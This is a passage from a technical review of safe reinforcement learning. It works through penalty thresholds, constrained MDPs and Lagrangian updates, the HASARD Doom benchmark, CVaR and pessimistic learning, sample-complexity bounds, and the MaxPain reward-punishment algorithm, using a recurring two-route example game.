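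They tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach a series of goals without entering hazard zones. Any violation ended the episode. SAC, a standard algorithm, ignored the hazards, while WCSAC learned a constraint on them during training. RRL is the earlier recovery method. Each cell gives the average return, the share of test episodes with a violation, and the number of violations during training.

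| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | DoggoGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 12.6 / 75% / 12,375 | 16.7 / 73% / 14,850 | 17.0 / 91% / 31,450 |
| WCSAC | 7.8 / 5.5% / 5,739 | 18.7 / 3.5% / 6,199 | 1.1 / 1.3% / 10,825 |
| RRL | 1.2 / 7.8% / 408 | 1.8 / 4.3% / 1,006 | 7.0 / 22% / 546 |
| DEA-RRL | 14.1 / 3.5% / 236 | 15.4 / 9.1% / 786 | 7.0 / 4.8% / 706 |

On PointGoal1, DEA-RRL had the highest return and the fewest violations. On CarGoal1, WCSAC ended with a higher return and a safer policy than DEA-RRL, but committed about eight times as many violations during training. On DoggoGoal1, which has a more complex robot, DEA-RRL's return was less than half of SAC's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to slower exploration.

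The finished recovery systems were also attached to policies already trained with SAC. On PointGoal1, the dead-end version overrode 28% of actions and eliminated violations in 500 test episodes, with a return of 10.6. The earlier version overrode 55% of actions and had violations in 12% of episodes, with a return of 5.5. This supports the claim that a boundary drawn at dead ends leaves the agent more freedom.

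But the training counts leave out a lot of harm. Both recovery methods first learned from 2 million recorded steps, half from SAC's training and half from random play. Zhang and colleagues wanted this data to contain many failures, so they kept only the last 100 steps before each violation. If the 2 million steps were counted after that cut, they include at least 20,000 violations. In a game, these failures use only computing time, but a designer with a real robot would need a source for them.

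### How large a penalty must be

A simpler approach is to leave the agent unchanged and penalize failure. In the two-route game with gamma at 0.95 and a penalty of c for falling, the expected return is 0.95³ × (0.9 − 0.1c) for the short route and 0.95¹¹ for the long one. If c is below about 2.37, the best policy takes the short route and falls in 10% of episodes. Above that, it takes the long route and never falls.

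If the pit is deep, so that the penalty arrives k steps after the agent loses its footing, the threshold becomes 2.37 / 0.95^k. This is 6.6 for a fall of 20 steps and 51 for a fall of 60 steps. The threshold rises because the agent discounts the penalty for every step of the fall, even though the route is just as dangerous as before.

Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any game that meets their assumptions, there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy avoids failure when started from any viable state. Each of these policies also solves the constrained problem, meaning that it earns the highest return possible without failing. Raising the penalty further does not change this, since these policies never incur it.

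The proof compares the best case for leaving the viability kernel with the worst case for staying. Staying has a fixed minimum value, whatever the penalty. Outside the kernel, failure comes within some maximum time T, so the discount can shrink the penalty by a factor of at most gamma to the power T. A large enough p therefore pushes the value of every exit below the value of staying. In discrete steps, a sufficient threshold is

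$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{exit}}-r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\text{low}}\right]$$

Here R_out is the highest reward per step in a doomed state, r_exit is the highest reward for any move that ends outside the kernel, and r_stay is the lowest reward for any move that ends inside it. V_low is the lowest return that the best safe play achieves from any viable state.

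The theorem assumes that the game has no chance events, that rewards are bounded, and that every doomed state leads to failure within a single fixed time limit. The agent must also start in a viable state. Massiani and colleagues expect a similar result for games with chance, provided that the agent can stay safe against every possible disturbance.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a simpler comparison, in which the agent pays C on every step forever after failing. An unsafe action earns at most the maximum reward for H steps before the penalties begin, and a safe one earns at least the minimum reward forever. Safe actions are therefore always better if

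$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

A penalty of C at every step, starting at failure, equals a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the single penalty must exceed the following amounts.

| Longest time to failure | Gamma 0.95 | Gamma 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 | 11 |
| 40 steps | 136 | 49 |
| 100 steps | 3,358 | 173 |

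These are worst-case figures, and many games need much less. They show how sharply the requirement grows when failure is slow and the agent is short-sighted. A longer horizon does not always help. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses reward while standing on a shelf and gains reward while falling off it. With their settings, the threshold falls from 27 to 4.4 as the time scale of the discount grows from 0.25 to 1, then rises to 5.4 at a time scale of 10. A far-sighted agent gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the reward it would lose by staying on the shelf.

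Where the designer puts the ordinary rewards can matter just as much. Massiani and colleagues computed penalty thresholds for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only the target state, any penalty above 0 was enough. When they rewarded being near the target position at any speed, the threshold rose to 111, because a satellite passing through too fast to recover still collected reward. When they penalised speed and thrust instead, the threshold was 136.

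A practical remedy is to apply the penalty when the character leaves the ledge, if the designer can detect that moment, so that the penalty isn't discounted over the fall. In the deep version of the two-route game, this brings the threshold back to 2.37 however deep the pit is.

Chance can make the requirement much larger. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study games without discounting and propose the penalty

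$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{K}$$

where D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that finishes. K is what they call controllability: roughly, the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the chance of a safe ending. If the agent's choices barely affect its chance of survival, a small saving elsewhere can outweigh them, and the penalty has to be large to compensate.

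Their theorem also states that any smaller penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, which cannot be true for every set of rewards. In the two-route game without discounting and with 0.01 subtracted per step, the formula gives a penalty of 12/0.1 = 120, but the long route is already better with no penalty, at 0.88 against 0.86. The formula makes more sense as a penalty guaranteed to be large enough for every task within a reward range than as the minimum for a particular task.

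### Limits of the penalty guarantee

Designers rarely know enough to use these formulas. The longest time to failure and the lowest value of safe play both depend on where the viability kernel lies, and a designer who knew that could just forbid the agent to leave it. Massiani and colleagues accept that the inputs are often hard to obtain and offer the formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers the threshold.

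Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty itself. It tracks the highest and lowest values it has seen and uses the gap between them as the penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. Each accident can lower the estimated values and so increase the next penalty. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but the agent still has to have accidents to learn from.

A very large penalty is safe in theory, but it can slow learning, and it causes trouble in games with no safe route. If the two-route game had only the short route, a penalty above 9 would give every attempt a negative expected return, and the best policy would be to idle at the fork forever. A penalty also cannot produce a chosen level of risk. A designer who would accept falls in 5% of episodes cannot get that rate by adjusting c, because the best policy's fall rate jumps from 10% to 0 at the threshold.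 The designer would need to set a limit on the expected rate of falls.

Even when the optimal policy is safe, the agent can die many times before learning it. No penalty, whatever its size, affects an agent that has never incurred it, and an agent that explores with random moves will sometimes walk off the ledge even after learning that it is dangerous. WCSAC used a constraint instead of a fixed penalty, but it also learned by trial and error. It committed 5,739 violations on PointGoal1 before reaching a final policy that failed in only 5.5% of episodes.

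Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. The proof relies on the penalty lowering the value of states from which failure is unavoidable without affecting viable ones. A network uses the same parameters for both, so a large penalty for failure can also lower its value estimates for nearby viable states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a network estimates the values.

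DQN clipped every reward in Atari games to −1, 0 or +1, which let one set of training parameters work across games with very different scores. But clipping can stop the designer from setting the size of a penalty relative to the other rewards, which determines the best route. Suppose the goal in the two-route game is worth 100 points and the pit deducts 300. The ratio of penalty to reward is 3, above the threshold of 2.37, so the agent should take the long route. After clipping, the ratio is 1. The short route now returns 0.69 and the long one 0.57, so the agent takes the short route however many points the pit deducts.

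Dividing all the rewards by 300 would fit them between −1 and +1 and keep their ratio, but a rule that keeps only the sign of each reward would still lose the ratio. The designer could instead spread the penalty over time. If the pit were an absorbing state that gave a reward of −1 on every step, the discounted total with gamma at 0.95 would be −20, well past the threshold, although no single reward would exceed the limit. A learner that treats the fall as an ordinary terminal state would count only the first −1.

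## Limiting harm and weighing bad outcomes more heavily

A designer can hold an agent to a chosen accident rate by writing that rate into the problem as a limit. A fixed penalty cannot do this. Alternatively, the designer can leave harm in the ordinary return and give the worst returns more weight. Both can make an agent more careful, but they require different information from the designer.

### A budget for harm

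In a constrained decision problem, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where r_t is the reward, c_t is the cost and d is the budget.

Suppose a fall in the two-route game has a cost of 1 and costs are not discounted. The expected cost is then the probability of falling, so a budget of 0.05 allows falls in 5% of episodes. The short route exceeds this limit, while the long route never leads to a fall. The best policy within the budget chooses between them at random, taking the short route half the time, for a return of 0.670.

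| Falls allowed | Share of episodes on the short route | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.569 |
| 2% | 20% | 0.609 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.670 |
| 10% or more | 100% | 0.772 |

An ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that every best policy for a constrained problem may be random.

The budget limits the average cost per episode, so it permits some deaths. A 5% budget allows about fifty fatal falls in a thousand episodes. When costs vary in size, an agent can also stay within its budget while suffering rare, large losses. An average loss of 50 health points per episode could mean losing 50 points every time, or 1,000 points in one episode out of twenty and none in the rest.

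Discounting the cost, as the general formula does, loosens the limit. Because the fall comes on the fourth step, the short route's expected cost drops from 0.1 to 0.086, and a budget of 0.05 allows falls in 5.8% of episodes. If the penalty for stepping into the pit arrives 40 steps later, the expected discounted cost is 0.011, so the agent could take the short route every time, fall in 10% of episodes, and stay well within its budget.

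### A penalty that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - d\big)$$

while a second update changes the multiplier λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] - d)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while the agent is under it, but never goes below 0. The designer chooses the budget, and the method searches for the penalty that enforces it.

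The routes in the two-route game are equally good when 0.772 − 0.1λ = 0.569, which gives λ = 2.03. This is the penalty threshold of 2.37 discounted to the start of the episode, since 2.37 × 0.95³ = 2.03. The table of budgets shows the same rate, with each extra percentage point of permitted falls adding about 0.02 to the return.

Suppose λ starts at 0, the learning rate η is 1, and the agent always switches immediately to the better route. At first it takes the short route, and λ grows by 0.05 per update. After 41 updates λ is 2.05, so the agent switches to the long route. Its cost is now below the budget, so λ drops to 2.00 and the agent returns to the short route. From then on it alternates between the two. Its average behaviour is exactly right, but under its policy at any given moment, the agent falls either 10% of the time or never.

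Fixing λ at 2.03 does not solve the problem, because both routes then have the same penalised return. An agent that always takes the short route cannot increase that return by switching.

Moskovitz and colleagues found the same swings in larger problems, including a version of Catch, a game in which a paddle moves left and right to catch a falling ball. The agent incurred a cost of 0.2 for each step in the three leftmost columns and had a budget of 1.0, enough for roughly one trip there per episode. With the ordinary method, the agent caught the ball but stayed too long on the left at some points in training, and at others stayed within the budget by ignoring balls that fell there.

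Their remedy, ReLOAD, changes both the policy update and the multiplier update. Each uses twice the latest gradient minus the previous one, which damps the swings. For the multiplier, this means

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(2C_k - C_{k-1} - d)\big)$$

where C_k is the expected cost at update k. In Catch, the ReLOAD agent learned to stay on the right until the last moment, then catch the ball within its budget. In a walking task with a limit on the robot's height, the ordinary agent usually ended up either lying down or walking normally and ignoring the limit. The ReLOAD agent learned a kneeling walk.

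Averaging several training runs can hide these swings. In the walking task, Moskovitz and colleagues found that the average looked stable while the individual runs swung sharply. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that any single agent has learned to score well and stay safe at the same time. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an existing benchmark used extreme limits, which rarely cause these swings.

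### Constrained agents in Doom

HASARD tests these methods in six Doom tasks where the agent must recognise hazards from the screen image. In Armament Burden, the agent delivers weapons to a base and incurs a cost for carrying too much. In Volcanic Venture, it collects items across platforms surrounded by lava, and in Remedy Rush, it picks up health items scattered among harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies with neutral characters nearby. In Precipice Plunge, it must descend a cave without long falls. In Detonator's Dilemma, it must shoot explosive barrels while bystanders wander among them.

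Each task has three difficulty levels. In Volcanic Venture, the platforms stay still on level 1, move to new positions at intervals on level 2, and also shake on level 3. An episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of play.

Tomilin and colleagues compared six versions of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Plain PPO ignores costs, and PPOCost subtracts them from the reward. PPOLag uses a Lagrange multiplier. PPOPID adjusts the multiplier with a controller that also responds to the current excess cost and how fast it is changing. PPOSauté adds safety information to the agent's input, and P3O changes the update rule. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with five random seeds per method. The table gives the average reward and cost on level 1 for plain PPO, PPOLag and PPOPID.

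| Task | PPO | PPOLag | PPOPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.68 / 109.30 | 7.51 / 52.41 | 8.99 / 49.79 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.64 / 172.93 | 42.40 / 52.00 | 45.23 / 50.53 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.78 / 52.44 | 36.37 / 5.25 | 38.19 / 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.61 / 41.06 | 29.09 / 5.61 | 43.27 / 5.03 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.42 / 475.62 | 147.24 / 44.96 | 231.53 / 43.91 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.67 / 14.28 | 21.49 / 5.62 | 26.51 / 5.25 |

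The constrained agents' costs cluster near 50 in three tasks and near 5 in the others. These values are apparently the default budgets. The agents gave up more reward in some tasks than in others. In Precipice Plunge, PPOPID cut the cost by 91% and kept 95% of the unconstrained agent's reward, because it could walk down a staircase instead of jumping. In Collateral Damage, it cut the cost by 88% but kept only 55% of the reward.

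Some of the lost reward is due to poor learning. PPOLag and PPOPID had almost the same cost in Precipice Plunge, yet PPOLag earned 84 points less reward. Tomilin and colleagues attribute PPOLag's difficulties to its constantly changing multiplier. PPOCost did better than either on the same level, with a reward of 237.72 and a cost of 0.69. The constrained agents were therefore far from the best available combination of reward and safety, so their results do not measure how much reward an agent must give up to be safe.

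But PPOCost depends heavily on the size of its penalty. In a separate series of runs on Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues multiplied the cost by 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 before subtracting it. The reward fell from 94.94 to 57.04, 18.30 and finally 0.00, as the cost fell from 50.49 to 0.03. Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 therefore stopped the agent from collecting anything. In Collateral Damage, the same doubling left it with a reward of 30.41, down from 64.79. (The agent with the weakest penalty scored nearly twice as much on Remedy Rush as plain PPO did in the main experiment, so these figures are best compared only with each other.)

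Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag on level 1 with budgets above and below the default. It stayed within each budget, and tighter budgets lowered its reward, though in some tasks not in proportion to the change in budget. They also replaced the small set of useful controls with Doom's full set, which has 864 combinations of key presses and two continuous aiming controls. PPOLag still stayed within its budgets, but its reward in Remedy Rush fell from 36.37 to 24.96.

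### When the budget is zero

HASARD also has a version in which any violation has immediate, severe consequences. For example, touching lava ends the episode, and exceeding the carrying limit makes the agent drop every weapon. In this version, PPOLag earned a reward of 1.15 or less in five of the six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute these low rewards to exploration being so dangerous that the agent learns to do almost nothing.

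The Lagrangian method itself may add to the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues argue informally that when the budget is zero, the cost can never be below it, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. This does no harm in the two-route game, because the agent soon settles on a route with no cost. But an agent that still had occasional accidents while exploring would face a growing penalty even as it became safer.

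Precipice Plunge was the exception. PPOLag learned to climb down, earning a reward of 194.4 with an average cost of 0.65. PPO and PPOCost jumped at the start, which ended the episode, and earned only about 38. Most of the reward lay below the first fatal drop, so an agent had to learn to survive before it could earn much. In Armament Burden, plain PPO also learned under the severe rules to leave heavier weapons alone without any cost signal, apparently because overloading forfeited the reward for everything the agent was carrying.

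### Training through rising difficulty

On the hardest levels, agents with a budget can become so cautious that they hardly learn the task. Tomilin and colleagues tested whether training on easier levels first would help, using PPOPID in two tasks where it did much worse on the harder levels. One group of agents trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, and another trained for all 300 million steps on level 3. The table shows their reward and cost on level 3.

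| Training | Remedy Rush | Collateral Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 only | 6.65 / 3.89 | 11.46 / 5.29 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 18.82 / 4.90 | 15.32 / 5.22 |

Reward nearly tripled in Remedy Rush and rose by a third in Collateral Damage, while costs stayed close to 5. The agents trained through all three levels even outscored those in the main experiment, which trained on level 3 for 500 million steps and earned 13.51 and 14.51. In Remedy Rush, the agent trained only on level 3 used less of its budget and earned much less reward, so its caution had no benefit. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that the same approach might help with zero budgets if the designer starts with a generous budget and gradually tightens it, but they did not test this.

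### Where the agent goes as it learns

Tomilin and colleagues also recorded where agents moved during training, combining the latest 1,000 episodes into heatmaps over the game map. They describe five stages for PPOPID on level 1 of Remedy Rush, over 100 million steps:

1. The agent moves at random and often runs into walls.
2. It learns to cross the map and collects many items, harmful ones included, so both reward and cost are high.
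3. It restricts its movements, which brings the cost below the budget.
4. It collects more reward while keeping the cost low.
5. It settles on a policy that earns a high reward within the budget.

This agent learned to score before it learned to be careful, contrary to the common intuition. But the method may have produced that order. The published settings list a multiplier of 0, apparently its starting value. If so, harm initially had no effect on what the agent was trying to maximise, and an agent that started with a large multiplier might have gone through a cautious stage first. Tomilin and colleagues also describe the sequence for only one method on one level of one task, and they did not measure how long each stage lasted.

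Other heatmaps compare finished policies. In Precipice Plunge, plain PPO dropped straight down the cave, while PPOPID followed the winding path. In Volcanic Venture, PPO circled the whole area, including the lava, to collect items, while PPOPID often crossed the centre, where it could avoid the lava. In level 2 of Detonator's Dilemma, PPOPID moved from the centre of the map to the lower part and then to the bottom right corner. The maps show where an agent went, but not whether it avoided a place because it had learned of a hazard there or because it found little reward.

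### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

A budget requires a separate cost signal. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, needs only the return. It is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G \mid G \le v_\alpha(G)\,\big]$$

Here v_α(G) is the α-quantile, the highest return in that worst fraction. If several outcomes tie at the quantile, the average includes only enough of them to make up the fraction. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome.

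In the two-route game with no penalty for falling, an agent that judges each route only by its worst 20% of episodes would prefer the long route. On the short route, half of those episodes are falls with a return of 0 and half are successes with a return of 0.857, for an average of 0.429. The long route always returns 0.569.

| Worst fraction considered | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.772 | 0.569 |
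| 50% | 0.686 | 0.569 |
| 30% | 0.572 | 0.569 |
| 20% | 0.429 | 0.569 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.569 |

The agent takes the safe route whenever the fraction α is below about 30%. As long as α is at least 0.1, the agent in effect treats the chance of a fall as 0.1/α instead of 0.1, so it switches to the safe route when this adjusted chance reaches 34%. In a related approach, the robust decision problem, the designer specifies a range of plausible models of the game, and the agent plans for the worst of them. If the true risk could be anywhere between 5% and 40%, a robust agent would plan for 40% and also take the safe route.

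CVaR can be a poor objective early in training, when the agent still fails often. If losing returns 0 and the agent considers only its worst 10% of episodes, every policy that loses at least 10% of the time scores 0, so a policy that wins 20% of its episodes scores the same as one that wins 85%. The score improves only once the success rate exceeds 90%. A designer might therefore start by training on the ordinary average (α = 1) and reduce α as the agent improves.

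The fraction can apply in two ways, which Mahajan and Seymour call precommitted and nested. A precommitted agent fixes the worst fraction of whole episodes at the start, while a nested agent applies the same fraction at each step. Suppose an agent must pass two pits in a row, each with a 10% risk, to earn an undiscounted reward of 1, and α is 20%. It falls in 19% of episodes, so the worst 20% are nearly all falls, and the precommitted value is 0.05. For the nested agent, the value is 0.5 just before the second pit and 0.25 before the first, so the precommitted agent is more cautious in this example. Mahajan and Seymour mention early results in the same direction for a gambling task in which people inflate a balloon that may burst.

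CVaR also needs more computation than an ordinary value function, because the agent has to estimate the distribution of returns as well as their average.

### Pessimism about later choices

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action in the next state. β-pessimistic Q-learning mixes in the worst one:

$$V_\beta(s') = (1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

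$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma V_\beta(s') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

This is ordinary Q-learning when β is 0. When β is 1, action values are calculated as if the agent will always choose the worst available action from the next step on.

This form of pessimism is about the agent's own future decisions. If the agent has nothing left to decide after the fork, the best action along each route is also the worst, so the pessimism doesn't affect its choice and it still prefers the short route.

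Now suppose that both routes run along a ledge, and at every later step the agent could jump off for a return of 0. With β at 0.1, each of these steps multiplies the value by an extra 0.9. The short route's value falls from 0.772 to 0.563 over three such steps, while the long route's falls from 0.569 to 0.179 over eleven. Pessimism makes the long route look much worse because the agent has more chances to make a mistake on it.

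The same mechanism can make an agent avoid places far from any danger. An ordinary Q-learner can assign a high value to a path along a cliff, because its estimates assume it will stay on the path. A pessimistic learner assigns lower values to the path and the places leading to it. Mahajan and Seymour describe research that uses this spread of low values to model anxiety, where β represents how strongly a person believes they will fail to avoid a threat later.

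### Learning more from bad surprises

Risk-sensitive temporal-difference learning leaves the prediction error δ as it is but gives positive and negative errors different learning rates:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \begin{cases} \eta^{+}\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ \eta^{-}\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases}$$

If η⁻ is larger than η⁺, bad surprises change the value more than good ones, and the agent becomes risk-averse. Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment in which more risk-averse people also learned faster from negative errors.

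On the last step of the short route, the agent reaches the goal 90% of the time. With small learning rates, the value of that step settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

$$Q = \frac{0.9\,\eta^{+}}{0.9\,\eta^{+} + 0.1\,\eta^{-}}$$

Equal rates give the true average of 0.9. If η⁻ is twice η⁺, the value falls to 0.82, but the agent still takes the short route. It switches to the long one when η⁻ is more than about 4.6 times η⁺.

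Unequal learning rates do not help an agent that has never reached the goal, because without a penalty its prediction error from a fall is 0. A cost signal lets such an agent learn from its first fall that the pit incurs a cost, but the agent has no reason to avoid the pit until the multiplier on that cost is above 0.

### How much caution slows learning

Mahajan and Seymour argue that there may be a fundamental trade-off between avoiding harm and learning efficiently. They cite two theoretical papers in support, one on constraints and one on sensitivity to risk.

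In *ReLOAD*, the paper on constraints, Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the final policy and multiplier settle on a solution instead of circling around it. Mahajan and Seymour write that the paper shows stricter safety constraints inevitably slow reward learning, but the theorems in its main text do not show this. The proofs assume a small enough step size and exact values for reward and cost, so they do not address how many games an agent must play. Moskovitz and colleagues also give a speed of convergence under stronger assumptions, but do not relate it to the strictness of the constraint. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover the harder problem of training a neural-network policy.

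Stronger support comes from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), which studies how many samples a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy. For a game with S states and A actions, and a policy that must not exceed its budget at all, the number required is roughly

$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where ε is the permitted shortfall in return and ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays within the budget. The paper also proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better on the hardest games of this kind. The long route in the two-route game never incurs a cost, so the margin is the budget itself. Cutting the budget from 5% to 1% would therefore multiply the bound by 25. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds a similar dependence on the margin for an algorithm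 that maximises average reward per step, though as an upper limit on the samples required.

The extra samples are necessary only if the finished policy must obey the budget exactly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies agents that learn by playing episodes of H steps and cannot choose which states to sample. If small violations are acceptable, its algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² samples, the same order as learning with no constraint. If no violations are acceptable, it needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). Setting a budget may therefore slow learning little or not at all if the designer can tolerate a slight overshoot.

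A tighter budget can reduce the best possible return. In the two-route game, a perfect policy earns 0.670 with a 5% limit and 0.609 with a 2% limit. HASARD's lower rewards under tighter budgets could therefore reflect a lower best possible return, slower learning, or both. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare each agent with the best policy for its own budget.

The paper on risk does prove what Mahajan and Seymour attribute to it, but for a particular measure of risk. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximise

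$$\frac{1}{\rho}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\rho R}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\text{Var}(R)$$

where R is the total reward and the approximation holds for small ρ. A negative ρ makes the agent averse to risk and a positive one makes it seek risk. In the two-route game, with the discounted return in place of R, the agent switches to the long route when ρ is below about −3.3.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, episodes of H steps, unknown transition probabilities, and fixed rewards between 0 and 1 for each step. It measures regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over all its episodes, on this risk-adjusted scale. For sufficiently long episodes and enough of them, in the hardest games, the expected regret of any algorithm over T steps is at least proportional to

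$$\frac{e^{|\rho| H/2}-1}{|\rho|}\,\sqrt{T \log T}$$

The first factor approaches H/2 as the agent becomes indifferent to risk. When ρ is −0.1, the factor is 1.7 times H/2 for episodes of 20 steps, 29 times for 100 steps and about 2,200 times for 200 steps.

These figures apply to games where the total reward in an episode can be as high as H. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise, the total never exceeds 1 however long the episode, so the penalty for caution should grow much less with length. The theorem also does not cover CVaR. With CVaR, an agent that learns only from its worst tenth of episodes has to play ten times as many to get the same amount of data.

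Fei and colleagues obtain the same bound for risk-seeking and risk-averse agents. In both cases, the objective can depend heavily on rare outcomes, which take many episodes to estimate.

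## Learning about reward and punishment separately

Some methods split the ordinary reward into gains and punishments, learn a value for each, and combine the two values whenever the agent picks an action. Constrained agents also count harm separately, but they do so to keep the total under a limit, which these methods don't set.

### The case for two values

Suppose one corridor leads to a reward of 1 but causes a pain of 0.5 on the way, and another leads to a reward of 0.5 with no pain. Ignoring discounting, an ordinary Q-learner gives both corridors a value of 0.5, so its estimates don't show that one of them is painful. An agent that learns the two separately stores a reward of 1 and a pain of 0.5 for the first corridor, and a reward of 0.5 and a pain of 0 for the second. If the designer later removes the rewards, the ordinary agent must go through the painful corridor again to learn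 that it is now worth −0.5, while the other agent still has its separate estimate of the pain.

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong et al., 2025) argues that animals and robots both need a separate fear memory. If an agent adds rewards and punishments into one total, later gains can offset early losses, even though an animal could die from those losses before reaching the gains. The paper calls a separate fear memory "un-erasable" because no reward, however large, can cancel it.

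But keeping two values may change nothing. If both values describe the same policy, they add up to the ordinary one:

$$Q(s,a) = Q^{+}(s,a) - k\,P(s,a)$$

where Q⁺ is the expected gain, P is the expected pain and k is the weight on pain. An ordinary learner that multiplies every punishment by k before adding it to the reward gets the same total. In the two-route game with a penalty of 1, both agents switch to the long route when k passes 2.37. Mahajan and colleagues concede that a single learner with higher punishment sensitivity might behave much as their fear system does, and they do not claim that the separate system is necessary. Part of their case is biological, since researchers have identified brain circuits for fear more reliably than any for punishment sensitivity.

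A separate punishment value can therefore change behaviour only if something stops the two values from simply adding up. Designers have prevented this by learning the punishment value for a different policy, mixing two policies instead of two values, or changing the weight on punishment as the agent learns.

### MaxPain

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, introduced an algorithm called MaxPain. It splits each reward r into a gain, r⁺ = max(r, 0), and a pain, p = max(−r, 0), and runs two learners side by side:

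$$Q^{+}(s,a) \leftarrow Q^{+}(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r^{+} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{+}(s',a') - Q^{+}(s,a)\big]$$

$$P(s,a) \leftarrow P(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,p + \gamma \max_{a'} P(s',a') - P(s,a)\big]$$

The first line is ordinary Q-learning on the gains. The second estimates the most pain the agent could bring on itself if it sought pain from the next step onward. Papers on MaxPain usually write pain as a negative number, so the maximum in the second line becomes a minimum. The agent then prefers moves with a low P.

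The original algorithm scaled the two values and combined them into one. Deep MaxPain, a later version with neural networks, turns each value into a policy and mixes the policies. As Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, describe it, the two policies are

$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) \propto e^{\kappa Q^{+}(s,a)}, \qquad \pi^{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s) \propto e^{-\kappa P(s,a)}$$

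where κ sets how sharply a policy favours its best move. The agent draws its move from a mixture with weight w:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w\,\pi^{+}(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,\pi^{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)$$

Mixing policies limits how much a large reward can outweigh pain. Suppose w is 0.5, the gain-seeking policy always takes a hazardous move, and the pain-avoiding policy takes it 10% of the time. The agent then takes the move 55% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 100 doesn't change this, whereas if reward and pain were summed, the larger reward would determine the choice. But mixing also keeps the pain-avoiding policy from ruling out the move. Even if that policy never takes it, the agent still does half the time, however severe the pain.

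Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a gridworld and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They report substantially better early learning and much safer early exploration.

### How far a warning spreads

The unusual part of MaxPain is its worst-case estimate of pain. For example, suppose an agent can move left or right along three cells in a row, A, B and C, with a pit just beyond C. Stepping from C into the pit causes a pain of 1 and ends the episode, and moving left from A leaves the agent in A. Gamma is 0.95. The table gives the pain value of each move under three assumptions about what the agent does afterwards.

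| Move | Always avoids the pit | Steps right 10% of the time | Heads for the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the pit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| C back to B | 0 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| A, staying put | 0 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The middle column evaluates a fairly careful policy that still makes some mistakes. Moving from A to B raises the expected pain by less than 0.01, which a small estimation error could hide. In the worst-case column, the same move raises the pain value by 0.045, which is enough to warn the agent in a cell three steps from the pit.

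The values in the middle column also shrink towards those in the first as the agent becomes more careful, so an agent that evaluates its own policy loses most of its warnings as it improves. The worst-case values depend only on the game, so in principle they are the same for a beginner and an expert.

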